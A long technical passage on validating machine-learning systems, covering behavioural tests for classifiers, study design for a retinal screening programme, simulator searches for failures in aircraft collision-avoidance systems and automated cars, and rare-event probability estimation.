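Some failures may come from the test rather than the model. BERT failed on 94.6% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", but its training data contained only positive and negative examples. Ribeiro and colleagues counted its answer as neutral if it gave a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds, a rule it had not been trained to follow. A team that sees such a failure rate should check the scoring rule before blaming the model.

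In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the types of test also apply to newer ones. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's typing errors and synonym swaps to large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* uses similar tests in medicine and found that small changes, such as reordering the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, could alter a model's answer.

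### Choosing the data

The eye programme can now match each requirement to a kind of test and a set of data.

| Requirement | Kind of test | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Catch disease on the new camera | Shifted | 3,000 consecutive patients at three community clinics |
| Limit false alarms | Shifted | The same patients |
| Catch disease in every group | Stratified | The same patients, plus extra recruits from small groups |
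| Same decision on either camera | Contrastive | 400 patients photographed with both cameras in one visit |
| Refuse unreadable pictures | Contrastive | 400 readable pictures, blurred until two graders can't read them |

The first test uses three clinics because performance varies between places. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reports that one retinal model's AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across ten outside datasets. FDA generally considers a single site insufficient and suggests at least three in different parts of the country. It also says test data should generally come from sites not used in development. Data from the development sites could hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature, as with the surgical ink.

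The patients should be consecutive so that nobody can leave out the difficult ones. Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues excluded 21 of their 760 pictures because an ophthalmologist had found them ungradable. That is reasonable for measuring how well a system reads good pictures, but the results can't show how it handles bad ones, which are common in practice. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Chinese evaluation of about 47,000 people in which only 40,665 had gradable pictures, so roughly one in seven did not. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, also name missing and low-quality images as a main difficulty of real-world screening. Artificial blur reproduces only one kind of bad picture, so the programme should also test the system on the unreadable photographs that turn up among its 3,000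 patients.

The camera comparison needs a baseline, because two photographs of the same eye with the same camera will sometimes lead to different decisions if the patient blinks or the nurse aims slightly differently. If 4% of decisions change between two pictures from the old camera, little of a 5% rate between cameras can be attributed to the new camera. The nurses should therefore take two pictures of the same eye with one of the cameras to measure this variation.

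FDA also recommends that the manufacturer withhold the test data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to it, and report any difference between the version it tested and the version it releases. Reporting these differences is important because retraining alone can substantially change a model's behaviour under stress.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

A measured accuracy p from n independent cases has a 95% margin of error of about

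1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 70%, 100 cases give a margin of error of 9 points either way, and 2,500 cases give 1.8 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. When comparing two groups with 100 cases in each, the margin on the difference is about 13 points, so one group could appear 10 points worse by chance.

Medical test sets often contain groups of very unequal size. The skin-condition data in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* included 2,619 cases with skin type III and only 109 with type V, a group the paper describes as too small to assess reliably.

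Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity. Suppose the retinal model truly catches 90% of disease, and the programme will accept it only if the whole 95% interval for sensitivity lies above 85%. With 140 diseased patients the model has about an even chance of passing, and with 300 the chance is about 80%. If one patient in ten needs referral, finding 300 diseased patients means photographing 3,000 people, which is where the figure in the table comes from.

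Those 3,000 people are too few to test many subgroups. Three age bands, two sexes, three clinics and two cameras make 36 combinations, averaging 83 patients each, about eight of them diseased. The programme therefore has to decide in advance which groups matter most. Its sensitivity threshold for groups is lower, at 80%, partly to make the test feasible. With this threshold, the test needs about 80 diseased patients per group to give a model with a true sensitivity of 90% the same 80% chance of passing. The programme can recruit extra patients with known disease from a hospital, but their disease may be more advanced and easier to see than the disease screening normally finds.

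The study by Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues shows how small samples can mislead. The team, which includes the system's developers, tested the system on four makes of camera with about 190 pictures each and concluded that it performed consistently across them. The samples are too small to establish this for sensitivity. On the Topcon camera, the system caught 93% of cases that needed referral, with an interval from 85% to 100%. On the Crystalvue camera, it caught every case, with a reported interval of 100% to 100%. That interval can't be right, because a perfect score on a few dozen diseased eyes is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 90%.

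For specificity, the same results contradict the conclusion. The system cleared 86% of healthy eyes on the Topcon camera (interval 80% to 92%) and 99% on the Zeiss (97% to 100%), and these intervals do not overlap. The pictures came from different patients, so the camera may not be the cause, but a clinic with the Topcon camera should expect more false alarms until the cause is known. Larger differences are possible with other products. Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which one system detected 100% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease on some cameras but 80% on another.

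FDA asks for enough patients to give a statistically reliable result for a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks for a reasonable number. This keeps studies affordable, but an approved product's subgroup figures may be too imprecise to rule out a dangerous gap in performance. A clinic whose patients mostly belong to one such subgroup should test the product on its own patients, or keep using human graders for them until it has enough data.

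### Coverage

Results on different stress tests are often only weakly related. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT and compared their rankings on several tests. Rankings on two spelling-mistake tests, which differed only in the genre of text, correlated at 0.8, but their correlations with rankings on two antonym tests were between 0 and 0.2. Among the image classifiers, accuracy on one kind of image damage had no clear correlation with accuracy on another. The copies in each comparison had nearly equal held-out scores, and results would probably correlate more strongly across a mix of good and bad models.

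Weak correlation between test results makes it harder to pass a whole suite. If 80% of copies pass each of five tests and the results are independent, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, pass all five. By the same arithmetic, a model that meets all five requirements but has only an 80% chance of passing each test will fail at least one by chance about two times in three. For a good model to have a 90% chance of passing the suite, it needs about a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes larger samples than a team would choose for one test alone.

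No number of tests proves that the suite covers everything important, but a grid like CheckList's makes gaps visible. The eye programme could list its conditions of use down the side and its hazards across the top, then look for empty cells. It would find, for example, that no test checks for missed disease in patients who have had laser treatment, which leaves scars on the retina. It could then add a test or exclude these patients from the domain. But the grid contains only conditions that somebody thought of, so nurses and patients from the community clinics should help write it.

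### Application tests and shared benchmarks

Writing tests for each application is expensive. A shared benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that everyone uses, spreads the cost and lets buyers compare products. If five manufacturers each test on their own patients with their own thresholds, a hospital can't tell whether the product with 95% sensitivity is better or was tested on easier cases. A manufacturer that writes its own tests can choose ones it expects to pass.

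D'Amour and colleagues argue for developing good practice in building stress tests rather than standardising on particular benchmarks. Even within medical risk prediction, one hospital may need a model that keeps working as its procedures change, and another may need one that works for a different population. If models' rankings on different tests are only weakly related, a good result on a benchmark for the first need is weak evidence that a model meets the second. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* reports that its stress tests found weaknesses that leaderboard scores did not show.

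Their case is stronger for deciding whether to release a model than for choosing which models to consider. A benchmark can't show how a model will perform with the community clinics' camera, nurses and patients, so the programme has to run its own tests before it relies on the model. Running those tests on every product on the market would be wasteful, so a benchmark is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist.

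Regulators are considering a similar sequence. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the "competency assessment" it outlines, which is loosely modelled on the training of doctors and starts with benchmark tests, followed by confirmation in clinical use. The level of scrutiny would depend on how autonomous the device is and how much its output matters to the patient. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which does not set policy.

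Tests written for one application can also be shared. CheckList lets teams save a test suite and run it on other models, and a hospital could publish its requirements and methods even if privacy rules prevent it from publishing its photographs. Other hospitals would still have to check that the tests suit them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* used cases written by clinicians from a single institution, and it recommends that others validate its numerical thresholds before applying them elsewhere.

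## Searching a simulator for failures

Hand-written tests cover only conditions that somebody thought of. They leave larger gaps for systems that act over time, such as automated cars, because a failure may require a sequence of events. For example, a pedestrian might hesitate just as the car's sensor mismeasures her speed. Engineers therefore use an algorithm to search for such sequences in a simulator, a program that imitates the car's surroundings.

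### The search loop

The search repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm chooses disturbances, which are chance events in the surroundings such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements.
2. The simulator applies the disturbances and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator reports whether the system violated the requirement, usually with a score for how close it came.
4. The algorithm uses this result to choose the next disturbances.

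The algorithm needs only to run the system, so the method works for neural networks that are too large to analyse mathematically.

The score comes from the requirement. For example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. If d_h and d_v are the two distances, a suitable score is

c = the minimum over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

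A negative score means the aircraft violated the requirement. A run that scores 200 came closer to failure than one that scores 2,000, so the search can favor variations of it. Without a score, the search would have no guidance until it found a failure by chance.

### Any failure or the most likely one

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three tasks. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, f(x) the resulting course of events, and p(x) the probability density of x under a model of the real surroundings.

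- **Falsification** finds any x for which f(x) violates the requirement.
- **Most-likely-failure search** finds the x with the highest p(x) among those for which f(x) violates the requirement.
- **Failure probability estimation** computes the chance that f(x) violates the requirement when x is drawn at random from p. This requires sampling methods of its own.

Falsification is enough if the system must never fail. But no car can avoid every collision, since an oncoming driver can always swerve into its lane at the last moment. When some failures are unavoidable, engineers learn more from the likely ones.

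Suppose a car measures its distance to a pedestrian four times, and the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a sequence of errors is −½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²), which is highest when every error is zero. Suppose the car fails to brake after either a single error of 4 or four errors of 1.5 in a row.

- The single error has a log-density 4²/2 = 8 below the peak.
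- The four smaller errors have a log-density 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5 below the peak.

The sequence of four smaller errors has e^(8 − 4.5), or about 33, times the probability density of the sequence with a single large error. A tester who looks only for the largest single error would miss the more likely failure. This ratio compares two exact sequences, but how often each type of failure occurs also depends on how many similar sequences cause it.

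### How the search chooses disturbances

One approach treats the whole sequence as a long list of numbers and optimises it. Simulated annealing, for example, starts from a random sequence and works as follows:

1. Change the sequence slightly at random and run the simulator.
2. If the new run scores closer to failure, keep the new sequence.
3. If the new run's score is worse by Δ, keep the new sequence anyway with probability exp(−βΔ).
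4. Repeat, gradually raising β so that the search accepts fewer bad changes.

With β = 0.5, the search accepts a change that worsens the score by 2 about 37% of the time. This lets it get past a point where every small change makes the score worse. The method needs only one score per run, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences.

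If each run takes a lot of computing time, Bayesian optimisation can reduce the number needed. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft. The search varies the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and the simulator produces the matching image.

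The detector either found the runway or missed it, with no score for near misses, so the statistical model predicted the chance of a miss for every combination of angle and distance. The search tried points where the model was uncertain, points on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and points inside the predicted failure region. It gave more weight to conditions likely in operation. The method covers all three tasks, but the time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs.

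Tree search builds a sequence one disturbance at a time and reuses promising beginnings. In Monte Carlo tree search, each branch of the tree is a disturbance that the algorithm has already tried, and each round has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + k√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average reward of runs through the branch, N counts visits to the fork, n counts visits to the branch, and k sets how much the search explores.
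2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, add a new disturbance.
3. **Rollout.** Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. **Backpropagation.** Use the run's reward to update Q for every branch on the path.

The square root term gives a larger bonus to branches that the search has rarely tried. After 100 visits to a fork, a branch tried four times gets a bonus of 1.07k and one tried 50 times gets 0.30k. Disturbances such as wind speed can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm also limits how quickly it adds new branches. Without this limit, it would hardly ever try the same branch twice.

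Reinforcement learning trains a second neural network to choose the disturbances. At each step, this network takes the state of the simulation and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that disturbances that led to high rewards become more likely. The network learns a general rule for choosing disturbances, so it can handle long runs, but training may take many simulations and can be unstable.

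### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by combining two aims in one reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward at each step as

- R_E, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure;
- log p(x | s), at every earlier step, where x is the disturbance and s is the state of the simulation.

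The algorithm maximises the sum of these rewards over a run. The sum of log-probabilities is the log of the product of the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total.

This works only if a failure scores much higher than a run without one. In the four-step example, with R_E set to 0 and log-densities measured from their peak, the failure with four moderate errors scores −4.5 and the one with a single large error scores −8. But a run with no errors, in which the car passes the pedestrian at 3 metres, scores −3, so the search would rank it above either failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this by giving any run without a collision a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance.

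The survey by Corso and colleagues gives log p, without a minus sign, as a quantity to minimise. This would make the search prefer unlikely disturbances, so it is worth checking the signs when implementing the method.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound is known only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can settle on a less likely one. The bound also doesn't limit the total risk, because many less likely failures can add up. They add that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, since p comes from those models.

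### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. Their tree search therefore chose a random seed for the simulator at each step and could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds.

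The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when not following an instruction from ACAS X. Their probabilities came from a model based on radar records of American airspace. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, but took five seconds to respond to the first one. A failure was a violation of the 500-foot and 100-foot requirement.

The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time as the search. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then looked for harmful manoeuvres, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

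Most of the two-aircraft failures needed a rare combination of events. In one, the aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude before a pilot had reacted. A three-aircraft failure was more clearly caused by the design. ACAS X aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so they came closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search can find real design faults.

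Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which one system fails and the other does not. They ran both systems with the same random seeds and rewarded the search when the tested system failed and the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. In some of the 28, ACAS X gave its warning later than TCAS because it is designed to avoid unnecessary alerts. A team could use the same method to find situations in which two retrained copies of a model produce different results.

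### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The researchers compared tree search with reinforcement learning in three scenarios. In the table, a reward closer to zero means the path to the collision was more likely.

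| Pedestrians' distance from the centre of the car's lane | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One at 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, at 2 m and 5 m on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

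Reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search each time. Part of the gap arose because tree search left small, unnecessary sensor errors throughout its sequences. Removing them would have improved its first reward from −131 to −71.

The comparison of speed is less clear. The paper states that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps tree search took, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. The tree search figures are also the average for one run multiplied by 100, to show how many steps it takes to be confident in the result. Compared with a single tree search run, reinforcement learning used about a sixth of the steps in the first scenario and a sixteenth in the third, but 43 times as many in the second.

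The second scenario revealed a fault in the car's software, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. A person who kept walking from the kerb could therefore be hit. The researchers suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, they blame the pedestrian for turning towards the car and see no reason to change the car.

### Repeated and unavoidable failures

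The search can return the same unhelpful failure many times. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and asked the search for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped.

They tried two changes to the reward. One was a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. They measured the difference by dividing each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between corresponding segments. With this bonus, the 25 failures included 4 in which a car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

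The second change, which they tested with one car and one pedestrian, counts a collision only if the car was at fault. They judged fault by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines safe distances and how to respond when a distance becomes unsafe. For example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second that brakes instantly at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity needs 11² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.8), or about 8.8 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the car can brake properly and still hit her.

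In most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault. With the new reward, it responded improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for over a quarter of the time steps. But the rules classify a response as improper only once a collision is imminent, so they may miss cases where the car should have slowed down earlier for people waiting at the kerb. A team that wants this kind of caution should write it into the requirement.

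Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try to recover the full range of failures. They work backwards from collisions to calculate v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. They then choose each disturbance with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Suppose a sudden acceleration by another driver has a probability of 0.01 and leads to a state with a 50% chance of a crash, while the chance is otherwise 0.1%. Then v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.006, and the simulation picks the acceleration about 83% of the time. If v is exact, every run ends in failure, and each failure appears in proportion to its real probability.

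Calculating v is difficult because the number of joint states grows so quickly with the number of vehicles. Each vehicle in their simulator has 900 possible states, so two vehicles have 810,000 joint states and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The researchers therefore calculate v for the tested car and one other vehicle at a time, and train a neural network to combine the results. They report that this method found more failures than their baselines with both two and five vehicles.

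Other work reduces the manual effort. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) notes that the earlier method needed a separate search for each starting condition. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a later network that takes the starting condition as an input, so one search can cover many conditions. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) does not need a hand-made closeness score. Go-Explore first runs a tree search, then uses reinforcement learning to make the results more robust.

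### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Lee and colleagues say this of their own search, which found no failure in 82 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and is difficult to apply to large systems.

Coverage measures at least show how thoroughly a team has searched. One method places a grid of n points with spacing δ over the possible disturbances and measures the distance dⱼ from each point to the nearest tested sequence:

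C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ

C is 1 if the team has tested every grid point, and 0 if no test came within δ of any of them. This measure is practical for the runway detector, where 50 values of each input give 2,500 points. But a disturbance with ten possible values at each of 50 steps gives 10⁵⁰ points, and no search can cover a meaningful share of them. For long runs, the survey suggests measuring how much of the simulator's state space the tests have reached and stopping when more tests hardly increase it. That is a reasonable stopping rule, but there could still be a failure among the states the tests never reached.

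### Scenarios written by language models

These searches vary events within an existing scenario, such as a crossing with one pedestrian. To create new scenarios, an engineer can give a language model an accident report or a traffic rule and ask for a script that the simulator can run. A search can then vary the speeds and timings to find when the car fails.

A script written this way has no reliable probability. The team can use it for falsification, but searching for the most likely failure also requires traffic data or expert estimates of how often such a situation occurs. Some scripts may be physically impossible, and others may repeat the same situation in different words. The team should check each script against physical limits, and can use the distance between paths to remove near-duplicates.

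The same loop can test an agent built on a language model, such as one that handles refunds for a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and its messages are the disturbances. The requirement might be that the agent never issues a refund without a receipt. Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each message, which the second model can provide because it assigns a probability to every word it could write. But real customers may write differently, so a failure that is likely in the simulation could be rare in the shop, or the reverse.

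## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

A search can show that an automated car could hit a pedestrian at a crossing. The decision to put the car on the road also depends on how often this would happen, so a team has to estimate the failure probability.

### Counting failures

The simplest method is to run n independent cases and count the failures. If the failure probability is μ, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives

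μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 cases can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that μ is below about 1 in 1,000. It can't claim much more, since a system that really fails once in 1,000 cases gets through 3,000 of them without a failure about one time in twenty. The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand runs past the same pedestrian on the same dry afternoon are worth far fewer than 3,000.

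Estimating μ, as opposed to bounding it, requires some failures. The estimate is the share of N cases that fail, and its relative standard error is

√((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(expected number of failures)

Getting the error down to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If μ is one in a million, that requires about 100 million cases, which would take one computer more than three years at one simulation a second. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to this accuracy takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples.

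*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving on real roads it would take to assess the death rate of automated cars. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

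Testing for milder outcomes takes much less driving. Police and insurers receive reports of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule, about 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a fleet crashes no more often than that. But this calculation assumes the fleet has no crashes, and Google's test cars had 11 in their first 1.3 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before its first mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, one contributor objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and assign the other 10% to a rate of 5. If the fleet then drives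 50 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises their confidence in the lower rate to about 99%. Without prior knowledge, they could conclude from the same miles only that the rate is below 6. The gain is large, but it depends on the initial 90%, which the engineers have to justify with other evidence.

### Importance sampling

With plain sampling, nearly every run ends without a failure. Importance sampling instead draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them to estimate the true probability of failure.

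Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in 1 of every 1,000 approaches to a crossing, and the car hits one in ten of those who do. A tester who simulates 1,000 ordinary approaches should expect 0.1 collisions, so she will probably see none. If she makes the pedestrian run out in half of the simulations, she will see about 50. She then counts each one as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, because she made its cause 500 times too common. The weighted total is about 0.1 collisions in 1,000 runs, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

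In general, let p(x) be the probability density of the disturbances x in real use and q(x) the density that the tester samples from. Let F(x) be 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

μ = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The second integral is the average of F(x) p(x)/q(x) over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it from N such draws:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

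This estimate is correct on average if q is above zero wherever failures can occur under p. The best q is the distribution of failures, F(x)p(x)/μ. Every weight would then equal μ, and one draw would give the exact answer. But writing down this distribution requires knowing μ, so practical methods approximate it.

A case with a known answer shows how much the method can save. Let x be a sensor error with a standard normal distribution, and suppose the system fails when x exceeds 4. The true probability is 3.2 in 100,000, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it within 10%. Now draw x from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 4. Half of the draws are failures, and their weights are

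w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x)

A draw of 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a draw of 5 has a weight of 0.000006. If non-failures count as zero, the average squared weight over all draws is e¹⁶ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or 5.5μ². The relative variance of one draw is therefore 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, so reducing the error to 10% takes 4.5/0.1², or about 450 draws.

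### A failure region that the sampler misses

If the system also fails when x is below −4, the true probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The sampler centred on 4 still gives an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, because it produces a value below −4 only about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws. The estimated standard error is still about 10%, because the tester calculates it from her draws, and all the failures among them are above 4. Repeating the procedure would give about the same wrong estimate.

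In theory the estimate is still correct on average, because one of those rare draws would have a weight in the tens of billions and would make up for all the estimates that were too low. But a test with a realistic budget is unlikely to include such a draw, so its estimate will probably be too low.

A tester who knows about both regions can draw half of the values around 4 and half around −4, which gives the right answer, again with about 450 draws. The hard part is discovering that the second region exists. Failures found by earlier searches are a good starting point, and the tester can centre part of the sampling distribution on each distinct kind.

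Another precaution is to take a tenth of the draws from p itself. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single unusual draw can't dominate the estimate. But these draws find new failure regions no faster than plain sampling. In the example, the tester would need over 300,000 draws in total to expect one failure below −4 among those from p.

### The cross-entropy method

In a real simulator, nobody knows in advance where to centre the sampling distribution. The cross-entropy method learns it in rounds:

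1. Start with the real distribution p, or an approximation with adjustable parameters such as means and widths.
2. Draw a batch of cases, simulate them and score how close each came to failure.
3. Keep the worst few per cent. If more than that many are actual failures, keep all the failures.
4. Weight the cases that remain by p/q, and fit the parameters to them.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the fitted distribution. When it produces enough failures, draw a fresh sample and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

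In the earlier sensor example, an error above 4 is a failure, and each round keeps the worst 1% of values. In the first round these are the values above 2.33, which average 2.67, so the next batch is centred there. About 9% of that batch exceeds 4. The weighted average of those failures is about 4.23, which is close to the best centre. Two rounds are enough to find a region that plain sampling reaches about once in 30,000 draws.

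The weak point is the shape of the fitted distribution. A single bell curve can't cover failures at both 4 and −4 without also covering the safe values between them. If its width is fixed and the first few extreme draws fall on one side, later rounds may sample only that side. If its width can grow, the curve may spread over both regions, but then many draws land on safe values and the weights vary more.

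O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to a complete driving system. They simulated the car under test and five others on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. A neural network controlled the other five, imitating human drivers in video recordings of real highway traffic. Each car's starting position, direction and speed were random, as were 404 numbers inside the network. The researchers counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the tested car, fell below a threshold.

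The first test was of a driving system that relied on lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 (3.1) | 20 (14.1) | 19.8 (8.9) |
| 0.15 s | 81 (8) | 100 (32) | 66 (15) |
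| 0.19 s | 1,330 (32) | 1,320 (115) | 1,080 (95) |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 (38) | 1,850 (136) | 1,640 (140) |

The learned distribution improved precision for the rarest events, which it had been trained to produce, but not for those below 0.20 seconds. The 100,000 runs also exclude training, which took another 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000). Once training is counted, the method saved no runs overall for this system. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.6 in the first row, half that of the cross-entropy method.

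It did better on a second system that drove by camera, for which each simulation took about 15 times as long. Training needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs, it estimated that times below 0.22 seconds would occur 59 times per million, with a standard error of 18. Plain sampling gave an estimate of 113 per million, with a standard error of 46. In simulations drawn from the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

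However, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds reported for this system. At 0.24 seconds it was 190 (31) against 432 (90), a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons share the same runs, so chance could explain all four gaps, but so could the cross-entropy method missing some kind of near-collision. A team with such a result should check whether the learned distribution gives a very low probability to any of the dangerous cases found in the plain runs.

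O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method found 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. That matters to an engineer looking for failures to fix, but the precision of the estimated failure rate also depends on how much the importance weights vary.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids weights. It divides the path to a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. If E₁, E₂, …, E_K are nested events, so that each can happen only if the one before it does, and E_K is the failure, then

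μ = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(E_K | E_{K−1})

For a car, the stages might be coming within 10 metres of another vehicle, then 5 metres, then 1 metre, then touching it. Six stages that each have a probability of 0.1 give a failure probability of one in a million. The algorithm estimates one factor at a time:

1. Draw M cases from p, score them, and set the first level so that the worst 10% are beyond it.
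2. Start a random walk from each of these survivors. Each step proposes a small change to the case, accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the proportions of p, and rejects any change that falls back below the level.
3. Continue until there are again M cases, all beyond the current level.
4. Set the next level at the worst 10% of these and repeat until the level reaches the failure itself.
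5. Multiply the fractions that survived.

A closely related method called splitting restarts the simulation from saved states instead of walking. When a run reaches the next level, the program saves the simulator's state and starts several copies from it with fresh random numbers. This works only if the simulator can stop and restart from a saved state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a wireless network degrades and then fails to recover.

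They also give an approximation for the relative variance, with M runs at each level and survival fractions pₖ:

relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM)

With six levels of 0.1, each term is 9/M and the sum is 54/M. An error of 10% requires M = 5,400, or about 32,000 runs in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The real saving is smaller because copies of the same run resemble each other, which is not included in the formula.

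The method depends on a score that accurately measures how close a run is to failure. If the score is the distance to the car ahead, the first stages discard runs in which that car is far away, including some in which a lorry is about to hit the tested car from the side. The estimate then leaves out most side collisions. Even with a good score, small random steps rarely move a run from one failure region to another, so if an early stage discards the few runs heading towards one region, later stages may never find it again.

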